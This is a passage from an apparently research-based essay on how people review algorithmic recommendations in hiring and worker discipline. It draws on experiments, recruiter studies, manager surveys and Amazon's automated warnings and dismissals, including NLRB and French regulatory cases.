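The researchers also varied how much control managers had. Letting managers adjust the final score did not make them more willing to use a low rating. But when they could change how the algorithm weighted different parts of the customer feedback, use of the low rating rose to 63%, about the same as for the high rating. *Using Algorithms to be Lenient*, apparently an earlier version of the study, also attributes this effect to managers' sense that they understood the process better.

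However, using the algorithm more often does not necessarily make ratings more accurate. A manager who can change the weights may be able to raise a favourite employee's rating while still making it look like the algorithm's. Employers would need to compare the adjusted ratings with an independent measure of performance to know whether the extra control had helped.

Leniency, like the random cancelling in the earlier example, can therefore produce a high override rate without good review. Suppose software rates 100 workers, half of them high and half low, and every rating is correct. At the rates in the experiment, managers would set aside 20 of the high ratings and 29 of the low ones. An auditor might be impressed that managers relied on their own judgment in 49% of cases, although that judgment could only have added errors.

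Leniency can also turn into favouritism. If managers cancel warnings to protect relationships, they will probably do it more often for the people they like or depend on. If two pickers each have 37 idle minutes, the one who eats lunch with the supervisor might keep a clean record while the other moves one step closer to dismissal. Lin and colleagues did not test this, but it follows naturally from the motive they found.

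Evidence from American courts suggests that poor overrides are common even among professionals. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang studied judges who could override an algorithm's bail recommendations. When they did, 90% of the judges performed worse than the algorithm, and most chose their overrides no better than chance. Judges do not have to work with defendants afterwards, so a wish to protect a working relationship is unlikely to explain the poor overrides.

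### How workers respond to automated bonuses and dismissals

Other experiments study the people subject to the decisions. Strobel (2025), in *The impact of process automation on performance*, paired 508 online participants as workers and managers. Each worker started with 120 points, worth a cent each, and decided how many to give up as "performance". The manager earned two points for every point the worker gave up. Workers who reached a threshold set by the manager received a 120-point bonus, at no cost to the manager. In the ordinary process, the manager set the threshold after seeing the worker's performance, whereas in the automated process the manager had to set it beforehand.

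Workers gave about 11 points less under the automated process, whether the manager or a random draw had chosen it. They did not consider it significantly less fair, but they expected its threshold to be about 11 points lower. In fact, managers set similar thresholds in both processes, so those who saw the performance first were no more lenient on average, even though leniency cost them nothing. That would fit Lin and colleagues' explanation, because these managers were dealing with strangers and had no relationship to protect.

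Strobel describes a 2023 laboratory experiment by Corgnet in which either a human or an algorithm decided which of two workers to dismiss. The algorithm always dismissed the less productive worker, while human bosses could choose freely. In one version, a human boss could overlook the productivity figures and reward the effort of a worker with a handicap. Workers tended to react more negatively to dismissal by a human than by an algorithm. Those who kept their jobs generally performed better when a human had chosen them, but the difference was not significant for most tasks.

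A worker may take a human's decision more personally because the human could have decided otherwise. That would be a drawback of discretion, but it would not show whether the decision was right. Neither experiment had a person review a recommendation from software, and both settings were far from a real workplace. *Experimental Evidence That AI-Managed Workers Tolerate Lower Pay Without Demotivation* (2025) notes that controlled experiments often fail to recreate the pressure of being watched in real time, and may give workers less freedom over how they do a task than they would have in a job.

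### Remedies for the individual reviewer

The most direct evidence from a personnel task concerns warnings, and it is discouraging. When warned, the students in *Check the box!* checked more but did not choose better. More specific instruction might work. In one of the flight simulations, participants who were taught what automation bias is and encouraged to verify the system did better than those who were only prompted to verify it. Telling an HR officer that the scanner log does not record spills would probably help more than a general reminder that errors occur.

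Explanations can make reviewers more willing to use software without making them better at finding its mistakes. The managers in Lin and colleagues' study used low ratings more once they felt they understood the calculation. But according to Strobel's review, telling managers how the algorithm worked did not increase their preference for it in Dargnies, Hakimov and Kübler (2022), *Aversion to hiring algorithms*. Neither finding concerns accuracy. In Peng and colleagues' hiring experiment, people accepted the simpler model's mistakes more often.

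Reviewers could also record their own judgment before seeing the recommendation. Kupfer and colleagues cite a 2021 personnel selection study by Langer and colleagues, in which people who processed applicants' information before receiving an automated ranking were more satisfied with their decisions and more confident in their abilities than those who saw the ranking first. This finding doesn't show whether their decisions were more accurate. Benk and Miller found that people accept weaker evidence once they have seen a recommendation, which is a reason to delay it, but that finding comes from word puzzles.

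Delaying the recommendation is also harder for dismissals than for hiring. An HR officer who opens a disciplinary file knows that the software has flagged the worker, even if the screen hides the recommendation. To prevent this, the employer would have to mix in files of workers the software did not flag, which would take more of the reviewers' time.

The best evidence on planted test cases comes from simulated process control, in which people supervise an industrial system, rather than from personnel decisions. Participants who had experienced the system's errors in training later relied on it less and checked it more, though this does not necessarily mean they made better decisions. Neither of the two hiring experiments shows whether such training works in hiring. Kupfer and colleagues planted errors only to measure performance, and all of Dell'Acqua's recruiters got feedback during practice,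 so there was no group without feedback to compare them with.

Test cases would be useful to employers even if they taught reviewers nothing. An employer that adds invented files with known answers to the queue can estimate how often its reviewers overturn wrong recommendations and how often they overturn right ones. The files have to look real, because reviewers who can recognise a test may be careful only during tests.

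Kupfer and colleagues came closest to testing required written reasons. Their third group expected to explain their choices afterwards and did no better. The test is weak because participants expected the questions after both tasks instead of with each decision. Their instructions also mentioned the GDPR, so the experiment could not isolate the effect of having to give reasons.

If people improve mainly when they have to answer for how they decide, the wording of the form could matter. People can easily answer a box labelled "reason for approval" with "exceeded 30 minutes". If the form had required an account of what the worker had said about each gap, Marta's HR officer would have had to find out or make something up.

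## What recruiters and managers do with recommendations at work

Workplace studies mostly rely on what employers and vendors already record, such as whom a recruiter contacted or how long a new employee stayed. Researchers have not planted errors in the software, as they can in an experiment, so it is harder to tell whether recruiters corrected its mistakes.

### A Danish platform where recruiters can skip the AI

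Recruiters at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, search a database of more than 180,000 CVs and contact suitable candidates for each vacancy. Since 2023, they have first seen a list of 100 candidates recommended by an AI model. They can check this list and then search for more people, or skip it and only search. In *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, Mesut Kaya, who works at Jobindex, and Toine Bogers analysed the logs for 58,765 vacancies between April 2023 and July 2025. Recruiters checked the list for 37,070 of these vacancies. They contacted an average of about 23 people per vacancy.

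The study measures fairness with the conditional demographic parity ratio, which is the share of available women whom the recruiter or the AI selected, divided by the same share for men. A ratio of 1 means parity. If 10,000 women and 10,000 men have their CVs online and recruiters contact 100 of the men, a ratio of 0.8 means they contact 80 of the women.

| Candidates | Ratio |
|---|---|
| All 100 AI recommendations | 0.642 |
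| The AI's top recommendations, as many as the recruiter contacted | 0.699 |
| People contacted from a list the recruiter checked | 0.791 |
| People contacted through searches after checking the list | 0.876 |
| Everyone contacted after the recruiter checked the list | 0.854 |
| People contacted when the recruiter skipped the list | 0.813 |

Recruiters' review made the AI's selection more balanced. On the vacancies where recruiters checked the AI's list, the ratio was 0.710 among the AI's top candidates and 0.791 among the people recruiters chose from the list. Both figures cover the same vacancies, so differences between jobs cannot explain the improvement.

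The study's other main finding, that recruiters and AI together produce fairer lists than either alone, is less secure. Recruiters decided for themselves when to check the list, often according to the industry and how difficult the vacancy seemed. The AI's top candidates had a ratio of 0.710 on checked vacancies and 0.699 overall, which implies roughly 0.68 on skipped ones. The skipped vacancies may therefore have produced less balanced lists whoever did the searching. That difference of about 0.03 is most of the gap between 0.854 and 0.813. (The paper gives this gap as 0.063, but its own averages differ by only 0.041.)

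A ratio below 1 does not by itself prove discrimination. Kaya and Bogers compared selections with all the CVs online, not with the people qualified for each job, so a month with many vacancies for electricians would lower the ratio even if every recruiter were fair. But when they compared candidates within each of 87 job categories, they found that recruiters over-represented men in about 85% of the categories. In childcare, where women had 64% of the CVs, the ratio was 0.73.

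### Why Danish recruiters corrected more than American participants

If the benchmark is the choices people made without AI, participants in the American laboratory experiment removed about a fifth of the severe racial bias for high-status jobs, while Jobindex's recruiters removed about four-fifths of the AI's gender imbalance. The comparison is rough because the Jobindex benchmark comes from the skipped vacancies.

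Jobindex's recruiters could depart from the recommendations much more freely than the Americans, who had to choose three of five résumés. The Danes could ignore most of a list of 100 and look elsewhere. They also used the same software for up to 27 months. Over that period, their selections became more balanced when they checked the list, possibly because they learned its weaknesses.

Another difference is that Jobindex hides candidates' names, photos and gender from recruiters. Kaya and Bogers suggest that the AI may have learned its bias from an earlier period, when recruiters could still see names and photos. If so, today's recruiters could have corrected the bias without noticing it, because the screen hid the details that had influenced earlier recruiters.

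Kaya and Bogers instead emphasise deliberation. Among recommended candidates, the ratio was 0.650 for those recruiters saw, 0.743 for those they clicked on and 0.791 for those they contacted. But the study did not vary how long recruiters deliberated, and the software's ranking partly determines whom they see first. Differences between individual recruiters explained only 2.7% of the variation in fairness, so replacing the less fair recruiters would probably change little.

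Jobindex does not learn whom its clients hire, but it does know how candidates respond. More balanced lists drew slightly more positive replies (a correlation of 0.067), so balance did not seem to make candidates less interested. However, 71% of candidates never replied.

### Managers who overruled a hiring test

Researchers need to follow the people hired to find out whether overrides lead to better hires. Hoffman, Kahn and Li did this in *Discretion in Hiring* (working paper 2015, published in *The Quarterly Journal of Economics* in 2018), using records from a vendor of an online test. The study predates generative AI. The test asked applicants about their skills, their personality and how they would handle situations at work. An algorithm turned the answers into a green, yellow or red rating, but managers could hire whomever they liked.

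The 15 companies in the study hired for simple service jobs similar to data entry or call centre work. Half the workers who left had stayed no more than 99 days, including several weeks of paid training, so employers cared a great deal about how long workers stayed. When a workplace introduced the test, its new hires stayed about 25% longer.

The researchers then looked at 445 managers who made 91,000 hires after their workplaces had adopted the test. For each hire, they counted one exception for every rejected applicant with a better rating, then divided the total by the maximum possible. Suppose five green applicants and five lower-rated yellow applicants compete for two jobs. A manager who hires one of each has put one yellow applicant ahead of four rejected green ones, which makes four exceptions. The maximum is ten, from hiring two yellow applicants, so the manager's exception rate is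 40%. The average in the study was 22%.

Managers who made more exceptions hired people who left sooner. When a manager's exception rate was one standard deviation (about ten percentage points) higher, their hires left 6% to 7% sooner, or about a week earlier in a 99-day job. Hoffman and colleagues estimate that a company whose managers were all at the 10th percentile for exceptions would keep its workers about 15% longer than one whose managers were all at the 90th.

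If managers had overruled the test only when they had information it missed, those who made more exceptions should have hired better workers. The researchers conclude that managers often made exceptions because they were biased or mistaken. Some managers may have been looking for productive workers instead of loyal ones. But the vendor had data on output per hour for about a quarter of hires, and among them, managers who made more exceptions did not hire more productive workers.

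The data do not include job offers, so a manager who hired a yellow applicant after every green one had declined would wrongly appear to have overruled the test. The result held when the researchers looked only at cases with at least as many green applicants as jobs, where this should happen less often. But the study compares managers' averages, so it cannot show which individual overrides were mistakes. These managers also rarely supervised the people they hired, so they had few chances to learn from their errors.

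### Later studies of professional jobs and shops

In *Hiring as Exploration* (2020, revised 2024), Li, Raymond and Bergman studied jobs in which human judgment might be worth more. They used records from a large American company that was recruiting consultants, financial analysts and data scientists, and compared its recruiters' choices of whom to interview with those of two algorithms. The first algorithm picked the applicants with the highest predicted chance of being hired. The second added a bonus for uncertainty, so that if two applicants had the same predicted chance, it favored the one whose prediction was less certain, because interviewing that person would provide more information for later predictions.

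| Who chose the interviewees | Estimated share later hired | Share Black or Hispanic |
|---|---|---|
| Recruiters | 10% | 9.4% |
| Conventional algorithm | 32% | 4.2% |
| Exploring algorithm | 27% | 24.3% |

Both algorithms look far better than the recruiters at finding people the company would hire. But "hired" here means the applicant impressed the company's interviewers and accepted an offer, so an algorithm could do well by learning the interviewers' tastes. Li and colleagues had performance ratings and promotions for only a small group of hires, though these also favoured the algorithms. The study extends the doubts about human judgment to skilled work, but no recruiter saw the algorithms' choices, so it can't show what would happen if recruiters reviewed them.

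*After the algorithms* (Bursell and Roumbanis, 2024) studied people and software together, using employment records and job applications from one of Sweden's largest food retailers to compare traditional and algorithmic recruitment. Algorithmic recruitment reduced diversity, which the company had not intended. This was mainly because of how the managers and the algorithm interacted, rather than bias in the algorithm itself, so a test of the software alone could have missed most of the problem. The interaction appeared to help at Jobindex but not at the retailer, so employers cannot assume that adding a person will make a system fairer, even when the person and the software each seem acceptable on their own.

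Software may also help more in hiring for some jobs than for others. *Better Together* (2025) suggests that reports from AI interviews may be especially informative for junior technical jobs, because those applicants' résumés contain relatively little information.

### Recruiters who feel in control

Researchers who measure override rates assume that the software recommends something and a person then decides. Generative AI has made this sequence harder to observe, because recruiters also use it to write the criteria and summarise the evidence. Between September and December 2025, Surati, Bellini and Black (2026, *Resume-ing Control*) interviewed 22 people who recruit staff in the US. Most were sure they made the decisions themselves. But generative AI, which Surati and colleagues call an "invisible architect", had often written the job description, the interview questions and the scoring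 guide, or selected what the recruiter would remember from the interview.

One recruitment director's team used Google's Gemini to transcribe its conversations with hiring managers, identify the main themes, and produce questions and scoring guides that needed little further work. The director still insisted that his team did not use AI for real hiring decisions. In one case, his recruiters used a guide without noticing that its seventh item did not belong there, so candidates received scores on something nobody had asked them about, and the ranking was wrong.

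Suppose such a guide gives ten points for experience with large clients and none for training new colleagues. A recruiter can score every candidate carefully and independently and still reject the best trainer. A log would show no override, because there was no recommendation to override. The recruiter would have the authority to change the outcome but no reason to think it needed changing.

Some recruiters relied on AI output with little checking. One said that an AI agent approved 15% of her applicants and that she could move them to the interview stage "almost blindly". She still felt in control because she was responsible for the result and the agent followed her instructions. Another said she did not need to double-check the applicants her filter had removed. A third gave hiring managers AI summaries of interviews and said that people very rarely went back to the full transcripts.

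Recruiters also used their own judgment in ways that are hard to defend. Several had become suspicious of applications that matched a job too well, because applicants now use AI to adapt their résumés. One treated words in bold type as a warning sign. Others relied on instinct or on whether someone would fit the company's culture, a standard that can easily favour people who resemble existing staff.

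The interviews show how recruiters can lose influence without noticing, but not how often this happens. The researchers interviewed 22 people, all of whom had used generative AI in hiring. They recruited 19 by writing to 560 people on LinkedIn, and the other three through personal contacts and referrals. The researchers did not check the participants' work, so they could not tell whether leaving a transcript unread had led to a worse hire.

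### What HR professionals worry about

For *Exploring the Duality of Perceptions*, Tandon, Dhir and colleagues (2024) collected written answers from 58 HR professionals in the UK and the US. Many worried that software would reject good applicants who failed a fixed criterion, or reward people who filled their CVs with the right keywords. Some were uneasy that decisions went unchecked. One thought that managers' skills would atrophy, a worry that several of the American recruiters shared. A junior recruiter in Surati and colleagues' study was trying to rely less on ChatGPT in case she lost access to it.

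Another HR professional pointed out that an employer who pays people to check the software pays twice. Good review does require this, so an employer that bought software to save time may not want much of it. One respondent suggested an appeal process to reduce employees' fears. Tandon and colleagues found the professionals more cautious than hostile, and many saw benefits. Their answers describe worries and experiences, so we cannot tell from them how many good applicants the software rejected.

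### A survey of 6,000 managers

*Algorithmic management in the workplace* (OECD, 2025) covers far more workplaces in much less detail. It reports a survey of more than 6,000 mid-level managers in six countries about their companies' software. In the US, 90% said their company had at least one tool for managing workers, compared with 40% in Japan. The average for the four European countries was 79% (81% in France, 78% in both Germany and Spain, and 76% in Italy).

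The survey's 15 tasks fall into three groups:

- **Instructing workers:** drawing up schedules, allocating activities, assigning clients and giving instructions for a task.
- **Monitoring workers:** tracking completed work, working time, speed, location, conversations and messages, fatigue, and health and safety.
- **Evaluating workers:** setting targets, rewarding good performance, sanctioning poor performance and keeping a leaderboard.

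Evaluation tools matter most for discipline, and their use varies more between countries. About 90% of American managers reported at least one such tool, compared with 35% in the European countries and 11% in Japan.

The OECD counts tools that only collect data, so even an electronic time clock could qualify. These figures therefore do not show that software makes decisions in nine out of ten American companies. On the narrower question of automated decisions, Desmarais (2025) reports that a study by the research agency Visionary Analytics for the European Commission found that a quarter of Europe's workplaces use algorithms or AI to automate decisions that managers traditionally made.

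Sixty percent of the managers who used the tools said their own decisions had improved, and credited better information, greater speed and more autonomy. The reported gain in autonomy is surprising if software is taking over managers' work, but it resembles the recruiters' feeling of control. As in the European hiring experiment, such self-reports may not accurately reflect how people use software. American managers commonly thought the tools reduced bias, while European and Japanese managers were more likely to see no effect or an increase.

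Nearly two-thirds of users had at least one concern. The most common, at 28%, was not knowing who would be accountable for a wrong decision. Some 27% were concerned that the software's logic was hard to follow, and the same share worried about protection of workers' health. A manager who cannot follow the logic lacks part of what meaningful review requires, even if company policy gives them the final say.

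Nearly 90% of managers said their company had at least one safeguard, such as guidelines, audits or a complaints channel. Guidelines alone were enough to count, and the survey did not test whether the safeguards worked. It also cannot show how often managers rejected a recommendation, or whether they were right to do so.

### The applicants nobody hired

Even perfect records of every override would not show how rejected applicants would have performed. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, because the outcome, or "label", is known only for selected applicants.

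Suppose a recruiter turns down ten applicants whom the software recommended and hires ten others instead. A year later, six of those hires are still with the company. If four of the rejected applicants would have stayed that long, the overrides gained the company two lasting employees. But the company can't know how many would have stayed, so the true effect could be anything from a gain of six, if none would have, to a loss of four, if all ten would have.

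Hoffman and colleagues looked at applicants whom a manager had passed over but who got a job at the same workplace in a later month. Those rated green stayed 14% longer than the red-rated applicants hired ahead of them, and those rated yellow stayed 12% longer. Green-rated applicants also stayed about 4% longer than the yellow-rated ones hired ahead of them, but this estimate is too imprecise to rely on. The method is limited because these applicants were all eventually hired, so they may have been better than those who never were.

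Li and colleagues first looked only at applicants who had been interviewed, and found that a high score from either algorithm predicted hiring while the recruiters' preferences did not. They then used the results of similar interviewed applicants to estimate how the others would have done, which produced the 32%, 27% and 10% in the table. This method works only if recruiters saw nothing important that was missing from the data. That is plausible here, because they had little more than the résumé, but it would not be for a supervisor who had worked with someone for years.

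The third method compared strict recruiters with lenient ones, since the company assigned applicants to recruiters at random. If recruiters could recognise talent that the data missed, the strict ones should have let through better applicants. The applicants they let through did no better than those let through by the lenient recruiters.

A company could get more direct evidence by interviewing a few randomly chosen rejected applicants, without telling the interviewers who had been rejected. Otherwise, it may rely on whatever it can count. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* describes a recruiter search tool that raised a click-based conversion rate by 17% in a nine-day test, and cautions that such a figure reflects behaviour on the platform, not the quality of hiring.

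If an HR officer cancels a dismissal and the worker's performance stays poor, the employer will find out, but if the officer approves a wrongful dismissal, the worker is gone and cannot prove the software wrong by doing the job well. Reviewers who learn only from later events at their own company will therefore hear much more often about decisions that were too lenient than about ones that were too harsh.

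## Warehouse records on automatic warnings, dismissals and injuries

Automatic discipline in Amazon's warehouses is unusually well documented in public records, largely because workers complained to the National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), the US agency that enforces the right to organise, and Amazon had to respond. Its lawyers were defending it against charges of retaliation, and submitted internal rules, sample warnings and dismissal figures to show that the company treated everyone alike. They therefore had a reason to play down managers' discretion.

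### The dismissal notice that expired

A former worker at Amazon's Baltimore warehouse claimed that the company had dismissed them for complaining about a manager. A lawyer for Amazon replied in a letter on 4 September 2018 that software tracked each worker's productivity and generated warnings and terminations "without input from supervisors". Lecher (2019) made the letter public in *How Amazon automatically tracks and fires warehouse workers for 'productivity'*. The warehouse dismissed about 300 full-time workers for low productivity between August 2017 and September 2018, roughly 10% of its workforce according to CBS News' *Amazon under fire for software that recommends firing workers*.

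The NZ Herald quotes the letter at more length. The software generated a termination notice once a worker had two final written warnings, or six written warnings in total, within twelve months. This worker received three notices. They successfully appealed the first, and Amazon retrained them. The second came around Prime Day, Amazon's annual sale, when the warehouse was at its busiest, so someone decided against dismissing the worker that week and let the notice expire. Amazon dismissed the worker after the third. A person could therefore stop a dismissal, and at least once did so for a reason unrelated to whether the worker deserved it.

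Amazon disputed the account after it became public in April 2019. KUOW's *Amazon denies report that it fires workers by robot* quotes the company: "It is absolutely not true that employees are terminated through an automatic system." Amazon said its outside lawyer had made an error, that it was correcting the record with the NLRB, that it coached people who fell short, and that managers could intervene. A spokesperson confirmed to Business Insider that about 300 people had left the Baltimore site for productivity reasons, but said terminations had fallen over the previous two years, there and across North America.

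The lawyer had also written that managers could override a notice if someone had applied a policy incorrectly, so the two accounts are closer than they first appear. Neither makes clear whether a manager had to approve each dismissal or whether it went ahead unless somebody objected. That matters a great deal to a worker whose manager is busy. The worker withdrew the complaint, so no judge settled the point. (In what is probably the same case, listed as the NLRB's *Amazon, Inc* (2018), the agency approved the withdrawal nine days after the letter.)

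### What a supervisor could change

A Baltimore manager could presumably cancel a notice after finding that the software had judged the worker by the target for a different task. Managers had no control over the rates, so they could not cancel a notice on the grounds that the target was too high for anyone.

PressProgress' *Leaked Documents Show How Amazon’s Automated Systems Force Canadian Workers to Scan* reports that Amazon set its Canadian targets at the speed that 75% of workers reached or exceeded. About 250 of every 1,000 workers start out below such a target, however hard they all work. If the company replaces those 250 with faster people, the next target rises.

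The quality rule also compared workers with each other. Those in the bottom 5% could receive a written warning. The third warning was final, and after that they could lose their jobs. In the US, Amazon offered retraining to slow workers in the bottom 5%, according to Technical.ly. A manager can check whether a worker is in the bottom 5%, but some workers will always be there because the threshold is a fixed share.

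Managers had more say over time off task, the measure behind Marta's warnings. Vice's *Internal Documents Show Amazon’s Dystopian System for Tracking Workers Every Minute* (2022) describes a sample record from March 2019 at JFK8, the New York warehouse whose thresholds Marta's employer borrowed. A manager asked a worker about five gaps and excused two of them, 5 minutes for faulty equipment and 10 in the bathroom. The other three were 15 minutes when the worker went to the wrong floor, 10 minutes talking to a colleague, and 11 minutes the worker could not remember. They added up to 36 minutes, enough for a first written warning. If the manager had also excused the trip to the wrong floor, the total would have been 21 minutes, too little for a warning.

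Some of these reviews were detailed. In 2019, another JFK8 worker's scanner was idle for 3 hours and 57 minutes in one shift. The manager listed every gap, and the worker could account for 1 hour and 12 minutes, including 12 minutes of trouble with a workstation. The remaining 2 hours and 45 minutes exceeded the two-hour limit, and Amazon dismissed the worker. Managers also checked workers' explanations against video footage, which disproved one worker's account. Such footage could have confirmed Marta's spill.

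According to The New York Times' *The Amazon That Customers Don't See* (2021), the software treated idle time as the worker's fault until a manager entered an excuse, and one manager might be responsible for 50 to 100 people. Amazon limited the workload by telling managers to deal only with the "top offender" in each shift, and to move on to the next person if the first had a good explanation. This kept the number of warnings down but made them depend partly on luck. A worker with 40 idle minutes could avoid a warning on a day when a colleague had 50, but get one for the same 40 minutes the next day.

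### Three warehouses and 33,000 notices

In 2022, Reuters published figures that Amazon had given in another NLRB case. They cover all "disciplines", meaning warnings, suspensions and dismissals, in the year to April 2020.

| Warehouse | Notices | Approximate workforce | Notices per worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staten Island, New York (JFK8) | More than 13,000 | 5,300 | 2.5 |
| Robbinsville, New Jersey | More than 15,000 | 4,200 | 3.6 |
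| North Haven, Connecticut | More than 5,000 | 4,800 | 1.0 |

The last column overstates how many notices a typical person received, because high turnover meant that many more people worked at each site over the year than at any one time. The workforce figures for the last two sites also date from December 2020. Even so, Robbinsville issued more than three times as many notices per worker as North Haven. Different kinds of work could explain this, or managers could have applied the same rules more strictly. Amazon acknowledged to Reuters that some managers had wrongly used discipline instead of coaching.

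Many of the notices Reuters read were about very small lapses. One worker in New Jersey received a reprimand at 2:57 a.m. for six minutes off task earlier in the same shift. Another, in New York, had made four mistakes in a week of more than 15,800 correct picks. Amazon replied that these notices did not reflect its current policies, that less than a quarter of its feedback concerned things to improve, and that most of that was about attendance. The notices may well have been accurate, in which case a reviewer who checked the six minutes off task would have confirmed them.

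Amazon also told the New York Times that less than 1% of its terminations in 2019 were for low productivity or time off task. The company hired more than 770,000 hourly workers that year and its workforce grew by 150,000, so roughly 620,000 people left. If "terminations" includes everyone who left, 1% is about 6,200 people, and if it includes only dismissals, the number is smaller. JFK8 alone dismissed 18 people between 1 January and 25 February 2020 for exceeding two hours off task in a single day, according to an internal list that Vice obtained. At that pace it would have dismissed about 117 people in a year under this rule.

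### Mistaken dismissals and the end of "one bad day"

Dayana Santos's managers at Amazon's JFK8 warehouse had praised her for months when her bus was late one morning. Amazon sent her to a different department. After lunch, she did not get the new assignment she had been promised and somebody else was at her station, so she walked around the warehouse looking for another station while her time off task rose. Amazon dismissed her that afternoon. It later contested her unemployment benefits, but a judge sided with her because she had never had a warning and Amazon had not proved that she was off task.

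Dan Cavagnaro was trying to return from leave in the summer of 2020 when Amazon's attendance software mistakenly recorded him as absent without explanation and sent him notices for abandoning his job. He could not reach anyone who would correct the record, and Amazon dismissed him in July. It offered him his job back after the New York Times asked about him.

Cavagnaro was one of many workers who received these notices when the system that handled leave jammed during the pandemic. HR employees scrambled to save their jobs. Errors of this kind are hard for human reviewers to handle because a single fault produces many wrongful notices, all of which need review in the same few weeks. Amazon acknowledged some mistaken dismissals but would not disclose how many, and a spokeswoman suggested that they were outliers.

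Dave Clark, who ran Amazon's consumer business, announced the June 2021 switch to averaging time off task over a longer period. He wrote that this would give "more signal and less noise", and that Amazon measured time off task mainly to reveal problems with tools and only secondarily to identify poor performers. That stated purpose is hard to reconcile with guidance that told managers to look for a "top offender". Amazon also said it would no longer dismiss anyone for one bad day, and that people it had dismissed for one could be rehired. The announcement followed repeated questions from the New York Times about the policy and Santos, though Amazon said it had been reconsidering the rule for months.

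This change probably protected more people like Santos than careful review of each case would have, since it removed the rule that had caught her. Averaging helps less when a worker's scanner fails every day for a month, because that worker's average is bad too. Reuters reported that Amazon did not specify the length of the new period, so outsiders cannot calculate whom it would spare.

### A thousand dismissals by one HR coordinator

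Attendance cases show in the most detail how a reviewer works. Amazon workers have a balance of unpaid time off for unexpected absences. Software compares their schedules with the times they clock in and out, and deducts any time they miss. If the balance falls below zero, Amazon considers dismissing them. In *Amazon.com Services Inc*, NLRB members Murphy, Prouty and Mayer (2026) ruled on one such dismissal and affirmed a judge's detailed findings from 2023.

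The dismissal took place at a delivery station next to JFK8. Until October 2021, managers there had to talk to each worker with a negative balance, and local HR staff then checked for errors and for paid leave that could cover the shortfall. Heather Mirabal, who joined the HR office that summer, found that these talks and decisions were running late. So many workers had negative balances that dismissing all of them would have seriously disrupted the site. HR therefore gave final warnings to those who had enough paid leave but had not requested it in time. Amazon was also more lenient in Baltimore around Prime Day, when it needed the workers.

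On 24 October 2021, a central HR team took over. Joseph Gomez, a coordinator in Arizona, told the judge that he started with a daily list of workers with negative balances and checked whether each had spare paid leave, a pending leave request or an open complaint. If none of these applied, the team emailed the worker's personal address and allowed 24 to 48 hours for a reply. The team talked with workers who replied in time about what had kept them from work. It normally dismissed those who did not, and it did not reopen the case if a reply came late. Gomez testified that he had decided to dismiss more than 1,000 people since October 2021. The hearing ended in March 2023, so he averaged at least two or three such decisions a working day.

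Daequan Smith was one of them. On 17 October 2021, he complained that somebody was clocking him in and out at odd hours and that he was missing unpaid time. An HR employee elsewhere noticed entries on 16 October that did not match his schedule, and asked the local office to correct them and refund time if necessary. Mirabal replied to Smith on 25 October but addressed only the 17th and 18th. She said that his balance had been too small to cover his absences on those days, and that she could not see where the problem was.

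Two days later, the central team emailed Smith that he would lose his job unless he replied within 48 hours. Amazon's letter offering him a full-time position at JFK8 was dated the same day. Gomez dismissed him on 29 October. Smith checked his personal email once or twice a week and saw the warning on 3 November.

Gomez had the authority that meaningful review requires, and he made the decision without consulting a supervisor or anyone at the site. He confirmed that Smith's balance was minus 16 hours and that he had 29 minutes of paid leave. But the procedure did not include comparing the balance with the clock entries, and Smith's complaint no longer appeared among the open cases because somebody had closed it. Gomez therefore lacked the one piece of information that might have changed his mind.

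The NLRB rejected the claim that Amazon had dismissed Smith for supporting a union, although he won an earlier part of the case, about a manager who sent him home early and watched him closely. The judge found his time record muddled, with additions and deductions that could not be explained from the evidence. The Board found no proof that his manager had manipulated it. Neither the judge nor the Board ruled on whether minus 16 hours was the right figure, because the case was about retaliation and an honest mistake would have been lawful under the statute.

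A second NLRB case concerned deductions that followed Amazon's rules but broke the law. The software deducted unpaid time from workers who were on strike, a right that US law protects. HR staff could restore the hours by hand, and did for some other absences, but in several cases they refused to do so for strikers. One striker's balance fell from plus 2 hours to minus 5, though Amazon did not discipline her. In 2025, Amchan's decision in *Amazon.com Services, LLC* allowed the company to keep the automatic deduction but ordered it to restore the hours whenever it knew that a strike was the reason, even if the worker had not asked. This is sensible because the employer can predict the error, and otherwise every striker would have to notice the deduction and persuade HR to reverse it.

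### France's dispute over ten idle minutes

On 27 December 2023, France's data protection authority, the CNIL, fined Amazon's French logistics business €32 million. It ruled that Amazon had no legal basis for the three scanner indicators described earlier, which tracked fast scans, idle time and shorter gaps. It reasoned that workers might have to justify every short pause, and that Amazon already had plenty of other data for checking quality and safety. The CNIL also objected that Amazon kept all the detailed figures on each worker for 31 days, when weekly totals would be enough to assess and train people. Amazon said afterwards it had chosen to switch off the fast-scan indicator and raise the idle threshold from 10 to 30 minutes.

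On 23 December 2025, the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, held that all three indicators were lawful and reduced Amazon's fine to €15 million, as PPC Land reported. The court considered the idle-time indicator proportionate because it ignored pauses of up to ten minutes. The indicator for shorter gaps applied only immediately before and after scheduled breaks, and the fast-scan indicator flagged possible storage errors without requiring anyone to work at a particular speed. But the court agreed with the CNIL that Amazon had not justified keeping every indicator for 31 days.

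Both decisions create the same problem for reviewers as the AI Act's short minimum period for keeping logs. Deleting detailed records quickly protects workers from constant scrutiny, but it can destroy the evidence that would clear them. One solution would be to keep detailed logs only for shifts that led to a warning, and only for as long as the warning counts against the worker.

### Laws on warehouse quotas

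Several American states regulate warehouse quotas. California's law, which took effect in 2022, requires warehouse employers to tell workers in writing what their quotas are and what discipline they face for missing them. The law also bans quotas that are dangerous or prevent workers from using the bathroom or taking breaks, according to KQED's *California Fines Amazon Nearly $6 Million for Breaking Warehouse Worker Safety Rules*.

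California's Labor Commissioner fined Amazon $5,901,700 in May 2024 for violations at two warehouses, and the California Department of Industrial Relations announced the fine in June in *Labor Commissioner Cites Amazon Nearly $6 Million* (2024). The violations affected nearly 3,000 workers between October 2023 and March 2024. 404 Media's *California Fines Amazon $6 Million for 59,017 Separate Warehouse Violations* reports that the fine was $100 per violation, or about 20 violations and $2,000 per worker. Amazon appealed, arguing that it has no fixed quotas and evaluates people over a long period.

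Carrie Stone, who worked at one of the two warehouses, had a different experience. She told an advocacy group that Amazon had written her up for missing her rate by one point when she did not know what the target was, Athrappully (2024) reported. A worker in that position cannot tell whether the warning is a mistake. Written quotas therefore make it easier to contest a warning, even though legislators mainly wanted to make the work safer. (SB 947, by contrast, requires a notice only when the employer disciplines someone.)

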